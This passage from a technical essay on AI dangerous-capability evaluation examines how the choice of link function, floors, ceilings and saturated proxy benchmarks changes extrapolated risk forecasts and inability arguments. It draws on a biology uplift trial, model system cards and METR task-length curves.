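The direction of the error reverses when the anchors lie in the upper half of an S-shaped curve, where it is concave (flattens as the score rises). Suppose the anchors were 80% at a score of 40 and 90% at 60, and the developer wanted to know which weaker models fall below a threshold of 50%. This is the running example with both axes reversed. For a model that scores 12, the line predicts 66%, the logistic 56% and the Cauchy 25%. The clearing scores are −20 for the line, 5.8 for the logistic and 23.8 for the Cauchy, so the line is now the strictest of the three and clears no models.

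Even then, the reversal may not extend to a very low threshold. With steeper anchors of 60% at 40 and 95% at 60, the clearing score for a 50% threshold is 34.3 on the line and 36.8 on the logistic, so the line is slightly stricter. For a 1% threshold, the clearing score is 6.3 on the line and 0.6 on the logistic, so the line is more permissive. This always happens at a low enough threshold, because the line reaches zero at a finite score and the logistic never does.

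### How many participants it would take to choose

The six curves disagree at a score of 50, so a large enough study there could in principle tell them apart, but the existing study is far too small. Out of 50 participants, the line predicts 7.5 successes, the Cauchy curve predicts 6.7, and the other four fall in between. In the study, 7 participants succeeded. The standard error of that success rate is 4.9 percentage points, three times the gap between the highest and lowest predictions.

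The required size follows from the standard error of a proportion. If two curves predict rates that differ by d, and both are near p, then the difference equals two standard errors when

n = 4p(1 − p)/d²

The next table applies this to four pairs of curves, taking the outer rates of 10% and 20% as known exactly.

| Curves | Predicted rates at 50 | Participants needed at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and Cauchy | 15.0% and 13.4% | 2,000 |
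| Linear and logistic | 15.0% and 14.3% | 10,000 |
| Logistic and probit | 14.29% and 14.42% | 270,000 |
| Log and complementary log-log | 14.14% and 14.22% | 900,000 |

The linear and Cauchy curves are the easiest pair to tell apart. However, the new model just passes on the complementary log-log curve and just fails on the log curve. Telling those two apart would take about 900,000 participants, compared with 153 in the wet-lab trial that CSIS described.

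These figures are also optimistic, because an ordinary test at the 5% level misses a true difference of two standard errors about half the time, and the outer rates come from studies with errors of their own. If all three studies were the same size, each would need about 3,000 participants to distinguish the line from the Cauchy curve.

The published sample sizes for telling links apart are smaller, but still large for an anchor study. *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models* (Giles, 2016) describes two investigations. Chambers and Cox (1967) looked for the test of each model that was most likely to reject it if the other was true. By Giles's account, their simulations showed that such tests need relatively large samples to have much chance of success. Chen and Tsurumi (2010) compared five statistical criteria for choosing between the two models and found that at least 1,000 observations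 were necessary. None of the five worked well when successes and failures were about equally common.

The gap between 1,000 and 270,000 comes mostly from where the observations lie. Feiveson calculated in *probit vs. logit* (2010), a post on a statistics mailing list, that when the logistic curve is scaled to match the normal curve as closely as possible, the two differ most where one gives 97.0% and the other 97.9%. By the two-standard-error rule, about 1,200 observations at that point would separate them. Because the curves are symmetric, observations at the point where they give about 3% and 2% would work equally well. The invented anchors are much less useful for separating the curves because all three lie on a short stretch where any smooth curve is nearly straight.

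*Designs for discrimination between binary response models* (1988) proposes a procedure for placing observations so that a test has the best chance of distinguishing two curves. Under certain conditions, the best test has one degree of freedom, which for curves with two adjustable numbers means observations at three distinct scores. Three anchors may therefore be enough if they are far enough apart. A fourth anchor at 88 would need only about 320 participants to separate the log curve from the complementary log-log.

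With 50 participants per anchor, sampling error is an even bigger problem than the shape of the curve. If the logistic curve is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the new model's outcome rate runs from about 9% to 87%, which is wider than the spread of the six forecasts. With 5,000 participants per anchor and the same observed rates, the interval would narrow to 39–49%, and a developer who assumed the logistic curve would conclude with some confidence that the model is below the 50% threshold. But the log curve would fit the same 15,000 results just as well, and its forecast would still be 53%.

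### Tests and scores for the link

Statisticians have developed formal tests of whether a link is right. Pregibon (1980), in *Goodness of Link Tests for Generalized Linear Models*, treats the assumed link as one member of a wider family and tests whether a small step within that family would improve the fit. He approximates the effect of that step by adding a variable to the model, so the analyst can run the test with ordinary software. The statistics package Stata includes a simple version, based on an idea that Tukey published in 1949 and Pregibon developed. The analyst fits the logistic curve, calculates each participant's fitted log-odds, and then fits a second model with the fitted log-odds and their square as predictors. The square should add nothing if the link is right, so if it improves the fit by more than chance would explain, the link is wrong and the true relation is curved on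 the log-odds scale.

With three equally spaced anchors, we can test the logistic curve by comparing the two steps in log-odds. The observed log-odds are −2.197, −1.815 and −1.386, so the steps are 0.382 and 0.429. Their difference, 0.047, measures the bend and has a standard error of about 1.0. The p-value is 0.96, so the test gives no reason to doubt the logistic curve. But the expected bend would be only −0.11 if the outcome rate followed a straight line and +0.14 if it followed the Cauchy curve. With a standard error of about 1.0, the test would almost never detect either.

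Stukel's family has one shape parameter for each tail, so a similar test adds two variables. The first is nonzero only for participants whose fitted rate is above 50%, and the second only for those below. In the example, every fitted rate is below 50%, so the first variable is zero for all 150 participants and the data contain no information about the upper tail. The second variable is nonzero, but all its values come from fitted rates between 10% and 20%.

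Tests of the link work better when the observations cover the whole curve. *PROTEST* (2024) reports a simulation in which the logit was the true link and the complementary log-log was the alternative. The method measures how far the data are from each link and tests whether that distance exceeds what an analyst will tolerate. The logit did better at every sample size, and its advantage grew with more data. The simulated predictors varied enough that the true success rates ran from almost 0% to almost 100%. A set of anchor studies is unlikely to cover that range when the question is whether models have reached a dangerous level.

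An analyst can score several links and choose the best instead of testing only one. The most common score is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of adjustable parameters minus twice the logarithm of the data's probability under the fitted curve. A lower AIC is better. All six curves have two parameters, so their AICs differ only because of fit. In the example, the log curve has the lowest AIC and the line the highest, but the difference is only about 0.03, which means the observed results are less than 2% more probable under the log curve than under the line. Analysts usually attach little meaning to AIC differences below 2.

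The Bayesian information criterion penalises extra parameters differently, but its penalty is the same for all six curves, so it gives the same ranking as AIC. A more flexible curve would not score better on either criterion here. AIC adds 2 points for an extra shape parameter, which could improve the logistic's fit by only about 0.002 points. If an analyst reports that the plain logistic had a better AIC than a flexible family, the result reflects the penalty and is not evidence for the logistic shape.

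Cross-validation is another common way to choose a link. *Selection of link function in binary regression* (2019), for example, uses it alongside other methods to compare the probit, logit, Cauchy and complementary log-log links on international data about attitudes to immigration. With three anchors, the only practical form is leave-one-out, in which the analyst removes each anchor in turn, passes the curve through the other two, and measures the error at the removed anchor.

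| Curve | Error at 40 | Error at 50 | Error at 60 | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −2.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 | 1.7 |
| Probit | −0.6 | +0.4 | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| Logistic | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Complementary log-log | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Log | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cauchy | +0.7 | −0.6 | +2.5 | 1.2 |

The errors are in percentage points. The log curve clearly fits best, with an average error about one-seventh of the line's. A developer could easily present this as evidence for the log curve, but one participant's result could have overturned the ranking. If 8 people had succeeded in the middle study instead of 7, the line would have had the smallest average error of the six. The Cauchy curve, which has a smaller average error than the line in the table, would have had the largest, missing the anchor at 60 by almost 14 points.

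### Beyond the last anchor

Even if the three studies were large enough to measure the rates at 40, 50 and 60 without error, a link test, an information criterion or a leave-one-out error would still depend only on a curve's values at those scores. An analyst could bend the best-fitting curve in any direction above 60 without changing any of these measures.

Two ordinary logistic curves show this in the example. One uses the raw proxy score, as in the calculation above. The other uses the log-odds of the proxy score, so a score of 60 becomes ln(60/40). The second curve happens to have a slope of exactly 1, so the odds of success at the task are always one-sixth of the proxy odds. At a score of 40, the proxy odds are 2/3, so the task odds are 1/9 and the success rate is 10%. At 50, the proxy odds are 1 and the task odds are 1/6, a rate of 14.3%. At 60, the proxy odds are 3/2 and the task odds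 are 1/4, a rate of 20%. The first curve gives exactly the same rates at all three anchors, so testing more participants at those scores, however many, could not distinguish between the two curves.

The two curves give different results for both thresholds. For the new model, which scores 88, the proxy odds are 7.33 and the second curve gives outcome odds of 1.22, or a rate of 55%, compared with 44% on the first curve. The second curve's clearing score for the 50% threshold is 85.7, so the model fails. Its clearing score for the 1% threshold is 5.7, so a sufficiently weak model could pass, which was impossible on the first curve.

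Czado and Santner found that more data do not remove the error caused by a wrong link, and Burt, Berlinghieri and Broderick (2025) restate the classical explanation in *Wrong Model, Right Uncertainty*. When the chosen family does not contain the true curve, maximum likelihood converges to the member of the family that is closest to the truth where the data lie. They wanted confidence intervals that remain valid when the model is wrong, for problems such as estimating the effects of pollution in cities with few sensors. Their guarantee requires that observations accumulate around every place of interest. For places with no data nearby, they say that the data and their assumptions are too weak to determine the answer, even though those assumptions limit how fast the expected outcome can change from place to place. For a proxy evaluation, a similar limit on the curve's steepness would at least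 bound the forecast, but the evaluator would have to justify that limit without using the anchors.

Holding back part of the data is often recommended as protection against a misleading fit. Wang and Dey did this in their study of electronic payments, because a curve that follows random fluctuations can score well on the data it was fitted to. But a random part of the data covers the same range as the rest, so it tests interpolation. Leaving out the strongest anchor comes closer to the real problem. In the example, this means predicting the rate at a score of 60 from the rates at 40 and 50, an extrapolation of 10 points. The line's prediction was 2 percentage points too low and the Cauchy curve's was 2.5 too high, both well within the sampling error. The new model scores 28 points above the strongest anchor, where the same two curves differ by 41 percentage points.

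An analyst who cannot choose a curve from the data may want a principle for choosing a default. Zorn (2016), in *Four Reasons To Use Logit*, argues that when theory gives no reason to prefer a particular distribution, one should choose the distribution that adds the least information to what the data provide. This is the principle of maximum entropy, and for yes-or-no outcomes it leads to the logit. Zorn quotes two authors who call it "the most conservative approach" for that reason. The word "conservative" could mislead someone reading a safety case, because a curve that assumes little beyond the data may still be permissive about danger. In the example, the new model passes under the logistic curve. The principle also takes the scale of the proxy as given, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two logistic curves above.

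*On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* quotes a broader complaint about the logistic curve, which the mathematician William Feller made in 1971. Feller wrote that a huge literature had tried to establish a universal law of logistic growth, using long tables and statistical tests to show that the curve fitted human populations, bacterial colonies and the development of railways. He added that population theory relied on logistic extrapolations even though they were demonstrably unreliable. He did not dispute that the curve fitted, but objected that the normal, the Cauchy and other distributions fitted the same material as well or better, so the same observations could support contradictory theories.

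## Floors, ceilings and saturated proxies

The logistic, probit, complementary log-log and Cauchy curves all run from 0 to 100%, but outcome rates in real studies may not. Some participants in an anchor study succeed without any help from a model, and some would fail even with a perfect one. Proxy scores have limits too, since a model can guess some answers correctly and cannot score above the maximum. The limits on outcome rates and on proxy scores are easy to confuse, but they distort a fit in different ways.

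| Effect | Typical cause | Consequence for the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome floor | Some people succeed with only the internet | The curve levels off above 0 |
| Outcome ceiling | Some people fail whatever help they get | The curve levels off below 100% |
| Proxy floor | Models guess, or the test is so hard that they all score zero | Weak models crowd together at the left of the horizontal axis |
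| Proxy ceiling | The test is too easy, or faulty items put a perfect score out of reach | Strong models crowd together at the right |

The outcome floor and ceiling bend the curve, while the proxy floor and ceiling compress the horizontal axis, so that models of very different ability get almost the same score. Ho and colleagues point out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, two strong reasoning models, o1 and o3, would both probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older common-sense test. If outcome rates differ between two such models, a curve plotted against the raw score has to turn almost vertical to pass through both points.

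An analyst who confuses the two kinds of effect will try the wrong fix. A harder proxy test can spread out the strong models, but it won't address the problem of participants dropping out of the study. Adding a ceiling to the outcome curve won't separate two models that both scored 99.

### A sigmoid with its own floor and ceiling

The usual way to allow for an outcome floor L and an outcome ceiling A is the four-parameter sigmoid

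p = L + (A − L)σ(a + bx)

where σ is the logistic function. With L = 0 and A = 1, this is the plain logistic curve. Solving for a + bx gives

ln((p − L)/(A − p)) = a + bx

so once the analyst has fixed L and A, the four-parameter sigmoid is just another link function with two adjustable numbers. A threshold at or above A has no clearing score, because no model ever reaches it. A threshold at or below L has none either, because every model exceeds it.

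Suppose that in the invented example 5% of participants succeed with only the internet. At a score of 40, where the rate is 10%, the ratio (p − L)/(A − p) is 0.05/0.90, or 1/18. At 60, where the rate is 20%, it is 0.15/0.80, or 3/16. The ratio grows by a factor of 3.375 over those 20 points, while the plain odds grow by a factor of only 2.25. For the new model, which scored 88, the ratio is 3/16 × 3.375^1.4 = 1.03, so σ is about 0.507. The predicted rate is 5% + 95% × 0.507 = 53%, compared with 44% on the plain logistic. The forecast is higher because half of the successes at a score of 40 would have happened without the model, so the model's contribution tripled between the two scores, from 5 percentage points to 15, while the total rate only doubled.

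A ceiling usually works in the opposite direction. With a 60% ceiling and no floor, the ratio grows from 0.2 to 0.5, and the forecast for the new model is 39%. The table gives these results and a few others. Every curve in it passes through the two outer anchors.

| Floor | Ceiling | Rate at 50 | Rate at 88 | Clearing score, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 14.3% | 44% | 94.2 |
| 5% | 100% | 13.8% | 53% | 85.8 |
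| 9% | 100% | 12.4% | 84% | 74.2 |
| 0 | 60% | 14.4% | 39% | 110 |
| 5% | 60% | 13.9% | 44% | 97.6 |
| 0 | 45% | 14.6% | 35% | none |

A floor just below the weakest anchor's rate changes the forecast a lot, because nearly all of the rise is then due to the models. Using a 5% floor and a 60% ceiling together gives the same forecast as using neither, so an analyst who leaves out both could get the right answer by luck.

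With a ceiling of 45%, the developer may judge the new model and every later one incapable and release them. If the assumed ceiling is below the threshold, the predicted outcome rate can't reach the threshold whatever the proxy score, so a reviewer should ask for direct evidence of the ceiling.

A floor also rules out a fixed 1% threshold. If 5% of people succeed without a model, no model can bring the rate below 1%, so the threshold has to be a tolerated increase over the floor. If that increase is one percentage point, to 6%, the clearing score is 12.8 with the 5% floor, compared with 26.3 on the plain logistic. So a floor makes the verdict stricter for weak models as well as strong ones.

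We cannot tell from the anchors which row of the table is right. At a score of 50, the rows' rates range from 12.4% to 14.6%, a spread of less than half the standard error of the observed rate. Even if the outer rates were known exactly, we would need about 20,000 participants at that score to distinguish a 5% floor from no floor by the two-standard-error rule, and about 290,000 to distinguish a 60% ceiling from no ceiling.

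Moving the anchors to the middle of the curve doesn't help identify the floor L or the ceiling A. Suppose the rates were 40%, 50% and 60% at scores of 40, 50 and 60. A plain logistic passes through all three points exactly, and so does a sigmoid with a floor of 20% and a ceiling of 80%. Any sigmoid is nearly straight around its midpoint, with a slope of b(A − L)/4, so anchors there determine only the curve's height and slope, and a larger b can offset a narrower range. Here b is 0.041 for the first curve and 0.069 for the second, but both climb by about one percentage point per proxy point at the midpoint. The effects of L and A become clear only where the curve flattens. At a score of 88, the plain logistic gives 82% and the other curve 76%. If the threshold is 80%, the new model fails under the first curve, but no model can fail under the second because its rates always stay below 80%.

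The internet-only group of a trial gives an estimate of L, but A is harder to estimate. A group that works with a human expert could give a rough estimate, but a future model might be more useful than the expert.

### The cost of leaving out a floor or a ceiling

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, measured how much these terms matter in forecasts of benchmark scores. They trained nine language models of increasing size and used the eight smaller ones to predict the scores of the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. In their curves the benchmark score is on the vertical axis and the computing power used in training, C, is on the horizontal axis. Their formula is

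y = g + (1 − g)exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

Here g is the score from random guessing and corresponds to L. As C grows, the score approaches g + (1 − g)exp(−c), so c sets the ceiling. Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to groups of questions with similar difficulty, combined the forecasts, and converted the result into a score for the whole benchmark. They then repeated the procedure without the floor, without the ceiling term, and without either. The table gives the errors in percentage points for BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks), MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU-pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects).

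| Formula | BBH | MATH | MMLU-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor and ceiling term | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| No floor | 11.65 | 3.22 | 4.32 |
| No ceiling term | 4.10 | 1.36 | 3.96 |
| Neither | 8.85 | 2.70 | 4.20 |

Leaving out the floor alone did the most damage on all three benchmarks. Leaving out both terms did slightly less, probably because the two errors partly cancelled, as they do in the invented example.

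These errors all come from forecasts for one model, so the small differences may be luck. The conversion to the whole benchmark also used results from an existing model about the same size as the target, which makes the task easier than pure extrapolation. But the errors before that step rank in the same order. On BBH, for instance, they were 0.54 points with the full formula and 10.40 without the floor.

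An evaluator with three anchor studies could not copy the method. Xu and colleagues had some evidence about g and c because they tested eight models, and each answered every question 100 times. They also dropped groups of questions whose curves looked unsuitable for extrapolation, including those with a very low ceiling, and estimated the full score from the rest. For a dangerous capability, only one outcome may matter, and an evaluator can't drop it even if its curve looks unsuitable.

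Before fitting, they removed questions that every small model had failed on every attempt. They explain that a row of zeros doesn't imply that a larger model will also score zero, and can't be used to estimate when success will begin.

### What an anchor at the floor says about slope

Anchor studies can run into the same difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the wet-lab trial that CSIS described. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of the time, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

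The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6.

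Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Either pair would have given an anchor well above the floor. They calculate that, given the low rate they found in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

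As an anchor, this result lies at the floor, as far as anyone can tell. The slope of the four-parameter sigmoid at any score is

b(A − L)σ(1 − σ)

with σ evaluated at that score. At the floor σ is close to zero, so the slope there is close to zero whatever the value of b. A curve that stays low for the rest of the scale would produce the same result as one that shoots up a few points further on. The anchor does limit how much a model with that score contributes, here to roughly ten percentage points at most, going by the upper end of the confidence interval. It says almost nothing about how much a stronger model would contribute.

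A second anchor above the floor changes this. In the invented example, the floor is 5% and the rate at a score of 60 is 20%. If a very large study had also found a rate at 40 that was less than one percentage point above the floor, the ratio (p − L)/(A − p) would have to grow at least 17.6-fold between the two anchors. The forecast for the new model would then rise from 53% to at least 92%. Once a stronger model has shown an effect, a null result for an old model is therefore evidence of a steep curve, even though it can look reassuring.

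If every anchor is at the floor, the anchors don't determine b, but a fitting program will still return a value. In a related case, Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks in their data because most of the scores came from the flat part of the sigmoid. The same mistake with a dangerous capability would put the steep part of the curve too far to the right and make the clearing score too high.

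A finer outcome measure can reveal differences hidden by the floor. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with language models was ahead on 21 steps, and Hong and colleagues estimated a probability of 81% to 96% for each task that the models helped people get further. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Getting further through the early steps therefore doesn't guarantee more completions. A poor model might also mislead people and push the success rate below the internet-only rate, which a rising four-parameter sigmoid doesn't allow.

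The individual task of growing cells had the opposite problem, a very high floor. With language models, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% with only the internet (p = 0.059). If the decision threshold for that task were 50%, people without AI would already exceed it. An analyst who fitted a plain logistic curve to the 68.8% would credit the models with all of it, although they added at most 13.5 of the 44.7 points left to gain.

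The trial also shows where an outcome ceiling might come from. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as not completing the work. If every trial lost the same share, even a perfect model could not raise the measured rate much above 84%. Real attackers might give up more or less often than paid volunteers, so a trial's ceiling may not apply to them. AI models can have a similar ceiling because they fail some tasks that should be easy for them. These failures flatten the curves that the research organisation METR fits to task-length data.

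### Guessing and faulty items in the proxy

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, remove this floor by replacing the score Q with

(Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

They estimate Q_random by averaging the scores of ten very small models. When they extrapolate, they also leave out training runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores vary too much and disturb the fit.

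If the analyst uses the raw proxy score as x, this correction makes no difference to the forecast, because it only shifts and stretches the axis and fitting a and b compensates for the change. The correction matters a great deal on the log-odds scale, where the natural replacement for the proxy odds is (x − G)/(M − x). Here G is the score from guessing and M is the highest score a perfect model could get, which is below 100 if the answer key has errors. The next table uses this scale for the logistic curve through the two outer anchors.

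| Score from guessing (G) | Highest possible score (M) | Predicted rate for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55% |
| 25 | 100 | 44% |
| 0 | 95 | 62% |
| 0 | 90 | 79% |

The new model scores 88 in every row. If the highest achievable score is 90, the model has nearly reached it, and the curve implies a far stronger model than it would if 100 were achievable.

The evaluator can check both the floor and the ceiling without another anchor study. The scores of very weak models show what guessing achieves, and experts can review the questions that strong models get wrong to find faulty reference answers. Krajewski and colleagues assume in their main analysis that a perfect score is possible, but they acknowledge that popular benchmarks contain ambiguous and mislabelled questions and propose a version of their formula with a lower ceiling.

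Rescaling can't separate models that all score zero. The evaluator needs an easier test, or hints that raise the models' scores above zero.

### Reading a curve at the end of a saturated proxy

Saturation has become common in the safety tests of the most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether the model can run an online influence campaign by itself. A variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Such a high score cannot support an inability argument, but Anthropic did not take it as proof of the capability either. It classified the result as inconclusive because the test "appears saturated" and the targets were simulated people.

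Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, shows how a saturated proxy can hide improvement between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, reports a striking leap in scores on many benchmarks. But on the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, both Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 solved every one, according to *Section 3* of a set of online notes on the card. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 89%. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about the most capable models.

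Suppose the proxy in the invented example also had 35 questions. The table compares forecasts from the two logistic curves that fit the anchors equally well, one using the raw score and the other its log-odds.

| Questions missed | Raw-score curve | Log-odds curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 53% | 85% |
| 0 | 56% | 100% |

The raw-score curve gives every later model with a perfect score the same predicted outcome rate, 56%, however much better the model is. The log-odds curve jumps to 100% when a model answers the last question correctly. A common fix is to add half a right answer and half a wrong one before calculating the odds, which lowers the prediction to 92%. But the added halves are a convention and contain no information about the model.

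At the top of the scale, the forecast depends on one or two questions, which may have faulty answer keys, and on the analyst's choice of scale. The top is also the point farthest from the anchors. The six curves fitted to the raw score give forecasts for a perfect score that range from 40% (the line) to 85% (the Cauchy curve).

Saturated tests have already distorted comparisons between models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, one explanation for the belief that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equally good at cyberattacks is that many of the first benchmarks used to compare them were close to saturated. Epoch AI considers the released version of Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Both models have also saturated the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The Decoder's *New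 Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows that the institute's estimates for them are far above the earlier trend but very uncertain.

Scores can also bunch together well below the maximum. On a virology test with images, Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5, while experts average 22%. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, 59% to 56%. Anthropic regards such differences as unimportant, but in a curve fit they are errors of three or four points on the horizontal axis. The models may be about equally good at virology, or many of the remaining questions may be faulty, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

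Anthropic has stopped running some of its saturated tests. Its recent models beat the best human results on many automated AI research and development tasks, so the company did not give those tasks to Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model, which they did not think was close to replacing senior researchers, and on measures of how fast its own research was moving. According to *Section 2* of the same online notes, Anthropic's earlier conclusion about Mythos Preview, that catastrophic risks remained low, also involved judgment calls because the model had saturated many of the concrete evaluations.

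## Logistic and rival curves fitted to AI task-length data

The best-documented AI case of several link functions fitted to one dataset comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Its curves relate success to task length, not harm to a proxy score, so they don't directly estimate a dangerous capability. But the statistical problem is the same, and METR has far more data than anchor studies are likely to produce. Each model attempts about 230 tasks several times, and the results still don't show which curve is right.

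### Reading a time horizon off the logistic curve

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. For each AI model, METR assumes that the success rate on a task of length t is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where σ is the logistic function, and h and β are numbers estimated separately for each AI model. This is the logit link with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so they are even when t equals h, which makes h the model's 50% time horizon. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

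p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the expression in brackets is 1/4. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, at about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. Those values imply a β of about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task divides the model's odds of success by about 1.5.

The 80% horizon is calculated from h and β, which determine the whole curve, so it is not a separate measurement. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that if a model gets better at tasks it completes only 20% of the time, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall. METR would prefer a spline, a smooth curve pieced together from short segments, constrained so that success can only fall as tasks get longer. But it had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters.

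### Failure at a constant or declining rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. Suppose a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and a longer task simply has more of them. If the chance of failing is the same in every minute of human working time, the success rate is

p = exp(−λt)

where λ is the hazard rate, the rate of failure among attempts that have not yet failed. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is the model's half-life. A model that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

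Hamilton replaced this with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival data, in which the hazard can rise or fall during a task:

p = exp(−(λt)^k)

The shape parameter k is 1 for a constant hazard, above 1 if failure becomes more likely as the task goes on, and below 1 if it becomes less likely. Both curves are familiar links in another form. The failure rate under the Weibull is

1 − p = 1 − exp(−exp(k ln λ + k ln t))

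which is the complementary log-log curve for failure, with the logarithm of task length as x and k as the slope. Ord's curve is the same with the slope fixed at 1. Seen from the side of success, both are the log-log curve for tasks that a single mistake can ruin.

Ord argued that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic, with one parameter instead of two. His curve predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, 0.25, close enough given the noise. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about 0.10, though failures on very easy tasks account for part of that gap.

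Hamilton (2026) fitted the logistic and the Weibull to each AI model's results. On the Bayesian information criterion, the Weibull scored better for seven models and the logistic for seven. The logistic did slightly better in a combined analysis of all the models. The Weibull's estimated shape parameter was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. It was about 0.37 for people attempting the same tasks.

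Ord had already noticed that people did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would imply. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, would be only about 0.4%, but the observed rate was above 20%. A Weibull curve with Hamilton's shape parameter of 0.37 and the same 50% point gives 22%.

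The results persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he slightly prefers the Weibull to the logistic because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, though he concedes that the logistic fits slightly better.

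Hamilton interprets a shape parameter below 1 to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it survives the early part of a task. METR's scores can't confirm this because they record only whether an attempt succeeded, not when it failed, so the hazard has to be inferred by comparing different tasks of different lengths. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that mixing tasks with different constant hazards produces the same pattern. Suppose a model has a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks and three hours on the other half. It then succeeds on 46% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would predict 21% for two-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 32%, even though the hazard is constant within each task. A plausible mechanism is therefore weaker support for a curve than it may seem, because a quite different mechanism can produce the same curve.

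### From the median to the tails

Hamilton found that the logistic and Weibull horizons are about equal for success rates between 20% and 80% but differ greatly outside that range. The gap depends partly on how the two curves are lined up, and a hand calculation shows how much of it comes from their shapes alone.

Take a Weibull shape of 0.6, and make the two curves agree at the 50% horizon in both height and slope. At that point the Weibull falls by k ln(2)/2 per unit of ln t and the logistic by β/4. Equating the two gives β = 2k ln(2) = 0.832. At 99% success, the two horizons as fractions of h are

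Weibull: (ln(0.99)/ln(0.5))^(1/0.6) = 0.00086

logistic: (1/99)^(1/0.832) = 0.0040

so the logistic horizon is about 4.6 times as long. Ord reports a larger gap, with the Weibull 99% horizon only one-twentieth of the logistic one. His figure comes from the actual fits, whose slopes need not match at the median. If the logistic slope were 1 instead of 0.832, for instance, the factor would rise from 4.6 to about 12.

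The next table uses the matched curves for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, and adds the constant hazard for comparison.

| Success rate | Logistic | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14 seconds | 3 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 90% | 4.3 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| 80% | 11 minutes | 9 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 20% | 5.3 hours | 4.1 hours | 2.3 hours |
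| 10% | 14 hours | 7.4 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 1% | 251 hours | 23 hours | 6.6 hours |

Ord and Hamilton concentrate on the top rows because they want to know when an agent is reliable enough for useful work, but an inability argument depends on the bottom rows. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 100 hours, and the decision threshold is a success rate of 1%. The logistic curve gives this model a 2.1% chance of success, which is above the threshold, while the Weibull gives it about 0.002%, which is far below. So although the Weibull is the stricter curve for judging reliability, it makes it easier to conclude that a model is incapable of a harmful task.

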